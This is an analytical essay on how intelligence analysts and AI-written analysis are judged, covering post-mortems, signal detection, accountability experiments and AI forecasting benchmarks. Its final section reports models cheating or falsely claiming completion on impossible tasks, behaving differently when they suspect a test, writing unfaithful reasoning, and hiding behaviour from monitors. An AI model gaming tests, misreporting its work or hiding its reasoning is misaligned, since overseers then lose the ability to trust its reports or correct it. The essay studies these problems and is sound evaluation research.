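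Devlin and Jervis acknowledged in their study that a reviewer can read all the cables in order, while the analysts had received them in fragments, often late, and had deadlines to meet. One partial remedy is to look at what other informed people concluded at the time, as Jervis did with journalists and foreign governments, because hindsight cannot have affected judgments recorded beforehand. This comparison can show that a mistake was common, but not that it was unavoidable, since everyone may have shared the same bad assumption.

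### Studying only the failures

Governments rarely order a post-mortem on a success, which makes it difficult to tell what causes failure. Suppose analysts ignore alternative explanations in 60 of 100 papers, ten of the 100 prove badly wrong, and considering alternatives makes no difference to accuracy. Analysts will have ignored alternatives in about six of the ten failures. Reviewers who read only those ten will probably name this as a leading cause, although analysts did the same in about 54 of the 90 successes.

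The Senate committee blamed "groupthink" for the Iraq estimate, meaning that people had conformed to a shared view. Jervis suspects that analysts agree just as much when they are right, often because the evidence is good. Testing this would require studying successes, such as the CIA's analysis before the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. In 1979, Devlin and Jervis recommended studying both successes and false alarms.

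Picking out the people who were right about one failure can also mislead. The State Department official in charge of Iranian affairs was more pessimistic about the Shah than the CIA was, and events proved him right. But Devlin and Jervis thought the pessimists differed from the optimists mostly because they had long considered the Shah weak, and suspected that some of them had wrongly expected his fall before. An agency that rewarded them for being right in 1978 might therefore only be rewarding pessimism.

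### Lessons from the last failure

After a failure, reviewers naturally recommend changes that would have prevented it, but these changes can contribute to the next failure. The agencies discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that they had greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, so in 2002 they were determined not to underestimate them again. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld had also criticised the agencies for assuming that countries developing missiles could not adapt equipment bought for other purposes. Jervis thinks this criticism made analysts more willing to believe that Iraq would use its aluminium tubes in centrifuges.

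Some recommendations might not have helped even in the case that inspired them. The Iraq inquiries led to ICD 203, which requires analysts to consider alternatives. Reviewers also often propose a "red team" to argue against the prevailing view. Jervis notes that Israeli intelligence used a red team on Iraq's weapons, but its arguments persuaded nobody. Richard Betts, a political scientist quoted by Marcoci and colleagues, argues that changes to the analytic system can improve intelligence only marginally, and that people who expect more may become overconfident.

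An agency may also ignore a good post-mortem. Jervis received no response to the Iran study until six months later, when a CIA manager promised to invite him to a retreat about it. He never heard from her again. Turner and his deputies reportedly considered the study very harsh, and at first let only top officials read it. Training courses eventually used it. More than twenty years later, Jervis found several of the same errors in the Iraq estimate.

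### Finding causes

Despite these faults, post-mortems can look for the causes of a particular mistake, which the other methods of evaluation cannot do. For example, Jervis's discussions suggest why the Energy Department thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analysts may have believed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa because a technical fault had kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited those reports. If so, the remedy was a more reliable message system, and a tradecraft grader reading the finished estimate would not have discovered the need for one.

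A post-mortem can also compare analysts within a single case, which partly makes up for the lack of successes to study. The State Department's analysts rejected the claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger. According to Jervis, they did so because they thought Iraq would not risk a purchase that other countries were bound to discover, not because they had read the evidence more carefully than their colleagues. The comparison suggests that the agencies disagreed because of their assumptions about Saddam, so collecting more reports of the same kind might not have settled the disagreement.

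Three more recent cases would allow useful comparisons, but the public record on them is still thin in 2026. In 2021 the American agencies overestimated how long the Afghan government would hold out against the Taliban. The next year they correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but expected Kyiv to fall quickly. They then began an internal review of how they judge an army's will to fight, but do not appear to have published the results. The DIA's October 2026 guidance covers the same subject. In early 2025 Israel's armed forces released summaries of their inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They acknowledged that military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack and dismissed it as unrealistic, believing that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. This resembles the error over Iran, since a quiet border seemed to confirm the belief until the day of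 the attack. The military's inquiries did not cover ministers' decisions, and through 2025 the government refused to set up an independent state commission that could have examined them.

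## How analysts respond to being held to account

Analysts who have watched an inquiry blame their colleagues will probably write their next papers differently. Accuracy scores, tradecraft grades and readers' ratings can also change how analysts write. Anyone choosing a standard should therefore consider how analysts will work once they know they will be judged by it.

### Blame for misses and for false alarms

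In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that US agencies are stuck in a game of "accountability ping-pong". Blame for a missed threat makes them warn on weaker evidence, and blame for a false alarm makes them wait for stronger evidence. In signal detection theory's terms, they move their threshold for warning without improving their discrimination, which is their ability to tell real threats from false ones.

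Suppose an agency watches 100 tense situations, ten of which end in an attack. It warns of six and raises nine false alarms. After an outcry over the four attacks it missed, it starts to warn on weaker evidence. It now catches nine out of ten attacks, but its skill hasn't improved, so it also raises 36 false alarms.

McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, gives the standard measure of discrimination:

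d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 60 per cent becomes 0.25 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. Rates below 50 per cent become negative, so 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Before the outcry, the agency's hit rate was 60 per cent and its false alarm rate was 10 per cent (9 out of 90), so d′ was 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. Afterwards the rates were 90 and 40 per cent, so d′ was 1.28 + 0.25, which is also 1.53.

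If better methods raised d′ to about 2.0, the agency could catch seven attacks with six false alarms, improving on both counts. Alternatively, it could still catch nine attacks while reducing false alarms from 36 to about 21.

A count of correct calls would not show any of this. The agency judged 87 situations correctly before the outcry and 63 after it, but an agency that never warned of anything would have judged 90 correctly.

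Changing the threshold can be the right decision. The lower threshold let the agency catch three more attacks but produced 27 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if warning of an attack saves more than nine times what a false alarm costs. The defence minister who could mobilise for 2 and prevent a loss of 30 would want the lower threshold, because a correct warning would save her 28, or 14 times the cost of a false alarm. If mobilising cost her 9, a correct warning would save only 2.3 times the cost of a false alarm, and she would want the higher threshold. Ping-pong is a problem because the agency sets its threshold according to which mistake was in the news last.

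Laboratory studies provide good evidence that people change their thresholds when the consequences of errors change. McClelland thinks it reasonable to speculate that agencies do the same after a famous mistake, and points out that the false alarm over Iraq's weapons came soon after the agencies missed September 11. He also cites two naval incidents. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet but did not treat it as hostile, and it fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

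Pairs of events like these are weak evidence that a threshold has moved. The agency in the example made four misses and nine false alarms before it changed anything, so even with a fixed threshold, the next mistake after about 70 per cent of its misses would have been a false alarm. A researcher would need a record of all the warnings to show that the threshold had moved. Tetlock and Mellers also admit that nobody knows how much the agencies could improve. If the agencies already predict nearly as well as anyone could, more pressure can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

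Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to state probabilities and leave the threshold to policymakers. Agencies could also offer politicians a choice of accuracy scores that give different weights to misses and false alarms. But Tetlock and Mellers can see why politicians might refuse. Few would want to go on record as accepting any risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city, although zero tolerance, taken literally, would mean endless false alarms. Agencies would also take a risk, because their published scores might look poor beside a prediction market's.

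### A ten-month experiment

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested how forecasters respond to being held to different standards. During the final year of IARPA's forecasting tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. Some worked alone and others in teams. All took a 90-minute forecasting course and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether an EU country would have a confirmed case of Ebola by June 2015.

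The accuracy group received Brier scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half was for habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the course's guidelines. The mixed group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

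| Judged on | Brier score (0 to 2) | How often a reader revised a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The Brier scores are for each group's average forecast. The accuracy group's score was 16 per cent better than the process group's, and its lead grew while a question was open. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters, and on one measure of error the two groups were about equal overall. Since the Brier score penalises misses and false alarms alike, the accuracy group could not have scored better just by replacing one kind of error with the other.

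Each group did best at what the researchers had judged it on. The last column covers the outside raters, who could revise their own forecasts after reading an explanation. They did so more often when the process group had written it. For both groups, about 85 per cent of these revisions made the forecast more accurate. Per thousand readings, the process group's explanations would therefore have improved about 90 forecasts and the accuracy group's about 70.

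In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines were more accurate. But people rewarded for good process were less accurate than people rewarded for accuracy. One possible reason is that a habit can stop being a good sign of careful work once people are rewarded for it. Chang and colleagues limited this problem by not telling forecasters exactly which actions earned points.

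The experiment tested only one version of process accountability, and better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap. Chang and colleagues also report that a group not held accountable did much worse than a comparable group judged on accuracy (0.411 against 0.282). That comparison is less reliable because they did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random and gave them no training or feedback.

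The setting is a more serious limit, because the volunteers had clear questions, quick answers and no president hoping for a particular forecast. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made performance worse. Many of the most important intelligence questions are both highly random and politically charged.

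### How people game each standard

An analyst who expects to be judged by results can protect herself with vague wording. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates. Each had a page explaining terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly", but the drafters seldom used them and much more often wrote words like "could", which nobody can score. Tetlock and Mellers think agencies hedge to avoid blame. That motive is plausible but not well documented, and some analysts may just write that way. Accuracy scores would probably reduce the vagueness if the agency accepted only forecasts with numbers and dates.

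An analyst can also choose easy questions. If she averages 0.20 on 20 hard questions and adds 80 easy ones at 0.01 each, her average falls below 0.05. Or she can always predict that nothing will change, though she would then miss every coup. In RAND's *What Should We Expect of Our Spies?* (2011), a former National Intelligence Council official took comfort from the claim that anyone could beat professional weather forecasters in the same way, by assuming that today's weather would continue.

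Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, say it is easy to imagine analysts padding their scores with easy questions, but the case they document comes from business. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company. Chang and colleagues partly guarded against easy questions by comparing individuals only with others who had answered the same question. An agency often has just one analyst on a subject, so it could not make that comparison and would need someone else to choose her questions.

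Grading analysts on tradecraft can lead to box-ticking, which van Gelder's graders complained about. Chang and colleagues found that a few forecasters submitted explanations consisting only of text from a drop-down menu, but one person wrote about 60 per cent of these, so the habit was hardly widespread. Tetlock and Mellers fear that a whole agency could adopt the appearance of rigour to keep outside critics quiet. They also suspect that managers may give higher marks for process to analysts they agree with. Both fears are reasonable, but Tetlock and Mellers offer no measurements from the agencies.

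Customer ratings tempt analysts to please the reader. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, writes that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to the views of those they answer to. Inside the agencies, conformity is better documented than the padding of accuracy scores, because of a CIA survey that Gates described in 1992. But the complaints in the survey were mostly about managers, and they do not show that a feedback form ever changed a conclusion.

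People have less reason to game a score when little depends on it. McClelland describes Dutch weather forecasters who learned after a year that they had been overforecasting, and were markedly more accurate the next year. He also cites American hospitals that reported their infection rates to a confidential national system. Bloodstream infections in their intensive care units fell by 31 to 43 per cent during the 1990s. Other improvements in medicine may explain some of that fall, but both cases suggest that an agency could start by showing analysts their scores privately, without using them to decide promotions.

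Analysts may still resent the scores. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people tend to demand results from those they distrust but accept good process from those they trust. Critics of public schools want test scores, for instance, while critics of big companies want numerical targets for hiring minorities. If an agency introduced accuracy scores after a scandal, its analysts would probably see them as an accusation.

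### Whether a mixture cancels the weaknesses

Tetlock and Mellers recommend experiments that mix process and outcome accountability, and the one by Chang and colleagues had encouraging results. Their mixed group kept about 60 per cent of the accuracy group's lead in Brier scores and 70 per cent of the process group's lead in persuading readers. It did fairly well at both, although earlier research had suggested that people with two goals might pursue one and neglect the other.

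However, the volunteers had little to gain by cheating. When analysts' careers depend on their marks, combining several measures protects an agency only if a trick that raises one mark lowers another. Suppose an agency marks each analyst out of 100 for accuracy, tradecraft and customer satisfaction, then averages the three marks. An analyst who bends her conclusion toward her reader's view gains 30 points for satisfaction. She loses 10 for tradecraft, because her evidence no longer supports the conclusion, and 30 for accuracy. Her average falls by about 3 points, so she does better to be honest.

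If nobody can score the question, only two marks remain, and bending the conclusion to suit the reader raises an analyst's average by 10. The average rises by 15 if the grader shares the reader's view and misses the weak evidence. Combining the marks cancels out their weaknesses when outcomes are available, but on other questions the grader's bias can add to the reader's. An agency would probably do better to leave reader satisfaction out of the average.

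Averaging also lets an analyst make up for poor sourcing with a lucky forecast. Tetlock and Mellers describe a different mixture used in banking, where traders earn more for higher profits but must stay within risk limits. A trader who makes "too much money" by breaking the limits can lose his job. An agency could similarly require sound sourcing and reasoning before it gave any credit for accuracy. Analysts could still meet that minimum by box-ticking.

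## How AI-written analysis is judged today

Agencies have begun to give some of their analysts' work to AI systems. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor reported that no person took part in writing it (*CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). Ellis does not seem to have said publicly what the report was about or how the CIA checked it.

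Researchers now have good evidence on how accurately AI systems forecast, but much less on the tradecraft of their written analysis and almost none on whether the systems help anyone make decisions.

### What the CIA lets AI write

According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis expects the AI to flag trends, "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He also said it would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That claim is hard to reconcile with drafting key judgments, since a change of drafter was enough to reverse the conclusion of the Yugoslavia estimate.

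The CIA's OSIRIS platform already summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, promised to take "smart risks" with new technology but added that only people can decide which path to follow (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026).

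It is unclear whether any agency has published rules on how much of a finished paper AI may write, or on whether analysts must tell readers about it. ICD 203 presumably applies to an AI draft as it does to any other. Gerald McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, discussed the subject in a Belfer Center paper, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). But Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University writes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, that current frameworks "are not equipped" to answer how agencies should validate a machine's judgments or audit its influence.

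Pfaff wants analysts to separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. She also wants agencies to keep logs and review cases where AI led to a mistaken judgment. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals, but logs would at least make post-mortems easier. The CIA's Iran analysts misdated their own opinions by months, but a log would record what output analysts got from an AI system and when.

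### AI forecasters against the best people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests AI systems on questions about future events. Half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, the first named system to do so. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

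The human baseline is the weak part of this comparison, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

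Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Each season it compares a team of its professional forecasters, or Pros, with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that, on a typical yes-or-no question, the bots assigned the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the Pros did.

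| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Chance could easily explain a lead that small, but the result does not prove that the teams are equal. A rough calculation from Wilson's figures suggests the true gap could be about six points in either direction. Only the best bots came this close; a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

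On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's own fairly simple bots had come 37th out of 551. The winner among hundreds of entrants probably had some luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for AI systems taking three of the top five places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, still calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

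### How leaked answers inflate scores

In all these tests, the AI systems forecast before anyone knew the answers. Several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters were based on backtests, in which researchers ask a system to forecast closed questions as if they were still open.

Backtests are quick and cheap, but the model may have access to the answer. Its training data may cover the event, or a search engine may return a page that has an early date but was updated later. Even the choice of question can be a clue. If someone in 2026 writes a question about whether a particular small bank would fail in 2024, the bank probably did fail. Telling the model to ignore the outcome does not reliably solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, cites an experiment that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores between models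 told to ignore the outcome and models that had no information about it.

A small leak can change the result. On closed questions, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. A system no better than the superforecasters could have gained that lead by knowing the answers to fewer than 3 per cent of the questions. AIA Forecaster's makers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of its search results. If leaks fell at random, a system that read ten results for each question would meet at least one leak on about 15 per cent of questions. The backtest therefore cannot establish that the lead is real, although it may be, since not every leak gives away the answer.

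Developers still have good reason to use backtests, because they can rerun a bot on the same past event with different instructions. They can't do this with a human forecaster, who would remember how the event turned out. But an agency choosing between systems should give much more weight to live results than to backtests.

### How far the tests cover agencies' questions

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and are probably similar to those on the classified prediction market. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions that had resolved when it was published were mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

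For market questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by repeating it. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous critic, Dominus (2026), calculated that at least 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had done worse than the price, and that none had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. An analyst who wants to know whether a particular general will keep his command usually has no market price to start from.

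Kendall thought analysts should answer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the author thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. A policymaker can now ask an AI system for dozens of conditional forecasts in an afternoon, but many will be impossible to check.

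AI might be more useful for the questions nobody thinks to ask. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting firm Mantic, told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced models can write their own questions and assign probabilities to the answers. A system that wrote thousands of questions a week in 1956 might have included one about Hungary, but someone in Kent's office would still have had to notice it. There seem to be no published tests of whether AI systems pick out the questions that turn out to matter, or of how well they forecast from secret reports.

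The CIA also plans to have people and AI work together, which most of these contests do not measure. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved their accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. The assistant used GPT-4 Turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, an analyst who overrides one of those systems could easily make the forecast worse.

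### Grading AI drafts for tradecraft

Intelligence analysts found the classified market's prices hard to cite because the prices came without reasons. AI forecasters can write out their reasoning, so a grader could judge both the reasoning and the number. But no published study seems to have graded AI drafts against ICD 203, and the closest evidence comes from other fields.

*Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) had both people and AI models grade AI-written reports for peacebuilders. The people agreed with one another moderately, reaching at most 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models mostly gave higher grades. OpenAI's GPT gave its own reports a perfect 1.0, and Anthropic's Claude gave them 0.95. Meta's LLaMA graded more strictly, giving its own reports 0.78. People and models also identified different weaknesses. The models are now old, so the exact scores matter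 less than the risk that a model will grade too generously.

A model that grades too generously can agree with human graders on most papers and still be useless for finding bad ones. Suppose human graders pass 80 of 100 papers and a model passes all 100. The model agrees with them on 80 per cent of the papers but misses all 20 that they failed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, would be zero.

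*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) is a more careful attempt from cybersecurity. It presents a checklist for judging reports on security alerts, based on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Some items resemble ICD 203 standards, such as whether the main conclusion is clear and whether the writer states assumptions. The paper reports that a model using the checklist came closer to experienced practitioners' ratings of real reports than two earlier automatic methods did. This suggests that a grading model needs detailed criteria from people who know the work.

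Researchers could try something similar with ICD 203 fairly easily, because the Melbourne group already has suitable reports with human grades. Its individual graders were also unreliable enough that a model would not have to be very good to match one of them.

Sourcing is harder to grade because the grader has to compare the draft with the evidence behind it. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, raw evidence from 49 malware samples and five re-created attacks. The models were better than fixed rules at separating signs of an attack from harmless activity, but they found only a fraction of the signs human analysts had labelled and struggled to support every claim with the evidence. A tradecraft grader who saw only the finished report could not tell what the model had missed.

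Invented facts are a related problem. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies in July 2026. More than 20 of them named invented facts as a concern, but only one open-source intelligence system had a measured rate of invention. That rate was 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If each claim independently had a 4 per cent chance of being invented, a paper with 25 claims would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one invented claim.

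Palmieri and colleagues also describe two tests of AI that had very different results. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91 per cent and human experts averaged 72. The second test is much closer to what the CIA wants AI to do. It was modelled on analysts' real work and included sorting through reports, researching them and writing up the results. No model's reports were good enough for analysts to accept.

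### Whether anyone decides better

Palmieri and colleagues found that most research covers how AI collects and analyses information. They call verification, reporting, dissemination and decision support "systematically underexplored". They offer little evidence that anyone has measured whether decisions improved, though they do not claim that nobody has. In Vasan and colleagues' pilots, the models did not assess what would keep a shared report useful to its recipients, which is one reason to doubt that AI-written analysis improves decisions.

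The clearest figures come from betting. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting firm FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market. A developer at another firm, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That is almost sixteen doublings, which probably took luck and very large bets as well as good forecasts. People who lost money this way are less likely to make the news. Bettors' decisions are also unusually simple, since they know the price and the payoff and eventually learn the result. Mantic has worked for the British government, but there is no public account of what its forecasts changed.

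Cybersecurity teams would be a good place to test whether AI-written reports improve decisions. Like the road authorities that use weather forecasts, they make similar decisions every day and often learn soon afterwards whether they were right. A company could give the reports to a random half of its teams for a few months, then compare how many attacks each half stopped and how many false alarms it investigated.

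## Which standard could carry over to AI outputs no one can check

A cybersecurity team that acts on an AI-written report can often tell within weeks whether the report was right. An official who asks an AI whether China's leaders have decided to invade Taiwan may have to act before she can tell whether the answer was right, and she may never know.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem for researchers who want AI to help make later AI systems safe. Some tasks have no written criteria for success but are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, so people can agree on a wrong answer, as nineteenth-century physicists did about the ether that supposedly carried light. The paper's main example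 is a safety assessment that combines many experiments into one probability that a new AI system has no hidden objective. Such an assessment is much like a National Intelligence Estimate, and an error in it may be discovered only after someone has acted on it.

The standards for judging analysts have counterparts for AI, and each depends on an assumption:

| Standard | Counterpart for AI | What has to be true |
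|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score it on checkable questions and trust it on the rest | Its skill and candour carry over to questions nobody can check |
| Tradecraft | Grade its written reasoning | The reasoning produced the answer, and good reasoning leads to true answers |
| Customer ratings | Train it on people's approval | People approve of what is true |

This section considers customer ratings instead of decision value. Rewarding an AI for how well decisions turned out would be closer to what governments want, but the outcomes are unavailable in these cases.

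A developer can use any of these measures to test an AI or to train it. Unlike testing, training changes the system so that it scores higher, possibly in ways nobody intended.

### From checkable questions to the rest

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether we are justified in trusting them on questions that never resolve, because those answers can't be checked.

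Researchers instead train models on easy problems and test them on harder ones whose answers the researchers already know. In an early and encouraging example, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a model trained to grade answers to easy problems helped other models solve hard ones.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues sorted the questions in six well-known tests into ten levels of difficulty, based on thousands of models' past results. They trained models on one level at a time. The models gained most on neighbouring levels and less on distant ones, where they sometimes did worse than before training. On one test, training on the easiest level helped only up to about the middle of the difficulty range.

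These were small models, and the researchers trained them only to imitate correct answers, so the largest systems may do better. The researchers also found that human measures of difficulty, such as a question's school grade, barely matched how often models got it wrong. An AI that did well on questions an agency's analysts found hard might therefore still fail on one they considered easy.

The form of a question matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simple problems helped with more complex ones of the same form. When the same kind of problem came in a different form, the training helped very little or did harm, although training in two stages improved the results considerably. Forecasting whether a general will keep his post and judging what would persuade Iran's leaders never to build a bomb differ in both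 form and difficulty.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the official's situation. They trained some copies of a small model on mathematics problems with known answers and others on open-ended requests. For the open-ended requests, a second model, which had learned from people's preferences, scored the replies.

| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on open-ended requests |
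|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with known answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Open-ended requests, marked by preference | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable mathematics improved the open-ended replies a good deal, but less than half as much as training on preferences did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, had a win rate of only 30.3 per cent. These results are weaker evidence about judgment than they appear, because a separate model decided which replies were better, and a preferred reply is not necessarily truer.

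The AI must also be as candid about its doubts when its answers can't be checked as when they can. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. Newer models may do better, but an unanswerable intelligence question presents a similar temptation, since the honest reply may be that the evidence is inconclusive.

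Good scores on checkable questions cannot show that an AI is candid on questions no one can check. Suppose an agency thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an AI is equally candid on both. If the AI then does well on a thousand checkable questions, the estimate should stay at 80 per cent, because an AI that was candid only on checkable questions would have done just as well.

Models may also behave differently when they treat a task as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's flagship model by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51 per cent at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model either way.

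### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A grader can judge an AI's reasoning without knowing the outcome. Developers call it process supervision when a person or another model marks each step, and outcome supervision when they mark only the final answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Lightman and others with showing that marking the steps can work better in mathematics. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence still comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a grader can often check a single step. A grader could check few of the steps in an estimate of Iran's intentions.

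Many recent models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the usual tests. Researchers can ask for the answer without the reasoning, or insert an error into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably relied little on the reasoning. They can also reword the reasoning without changing the argument, and if the answer then changes, something other than the argument must be affecting it.

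Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models frequently go along with a user's false belief and write a plausible justification, even when they have the correct information. A tradecraft grader might well rate that justification highly.

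Some results are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, though a model may keep writing long after it has settled on one. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence that larger models are less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes them as generally more faithful.

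If a model's written reasoning is most faithful when the model needs it, that reasoning may become less faithful as models improve, because better models need it less often. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times longer.

OpenAI also measured how much a reader could learn from Astra's reasoning when nobody had encouraged the model to hide anything. A second model was used to infer from the reasoning what Astra had done or what had influenced it, and it was less successful than with the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the second model needed, and some of the reasoning was empty.

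The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at greater length. But in one set of health questions, apparently involving a patient's opinion, the added information changed Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently. An analyst who did this would be politicizing her paper. Still, Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did.

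OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's new architecture alarmed several outside experts, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

Less informative reasoning also makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI sees this as a sign that Astra behaves better, which may be right, since highly destructive acts are often visible without the reasoning. But OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, so Astra's count could be lower partly because it wrote less down. Van Gelder's idea of deducting marks for each flaw from a full score would have the same weakness, because an AI could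 raise its grade by explaining less.

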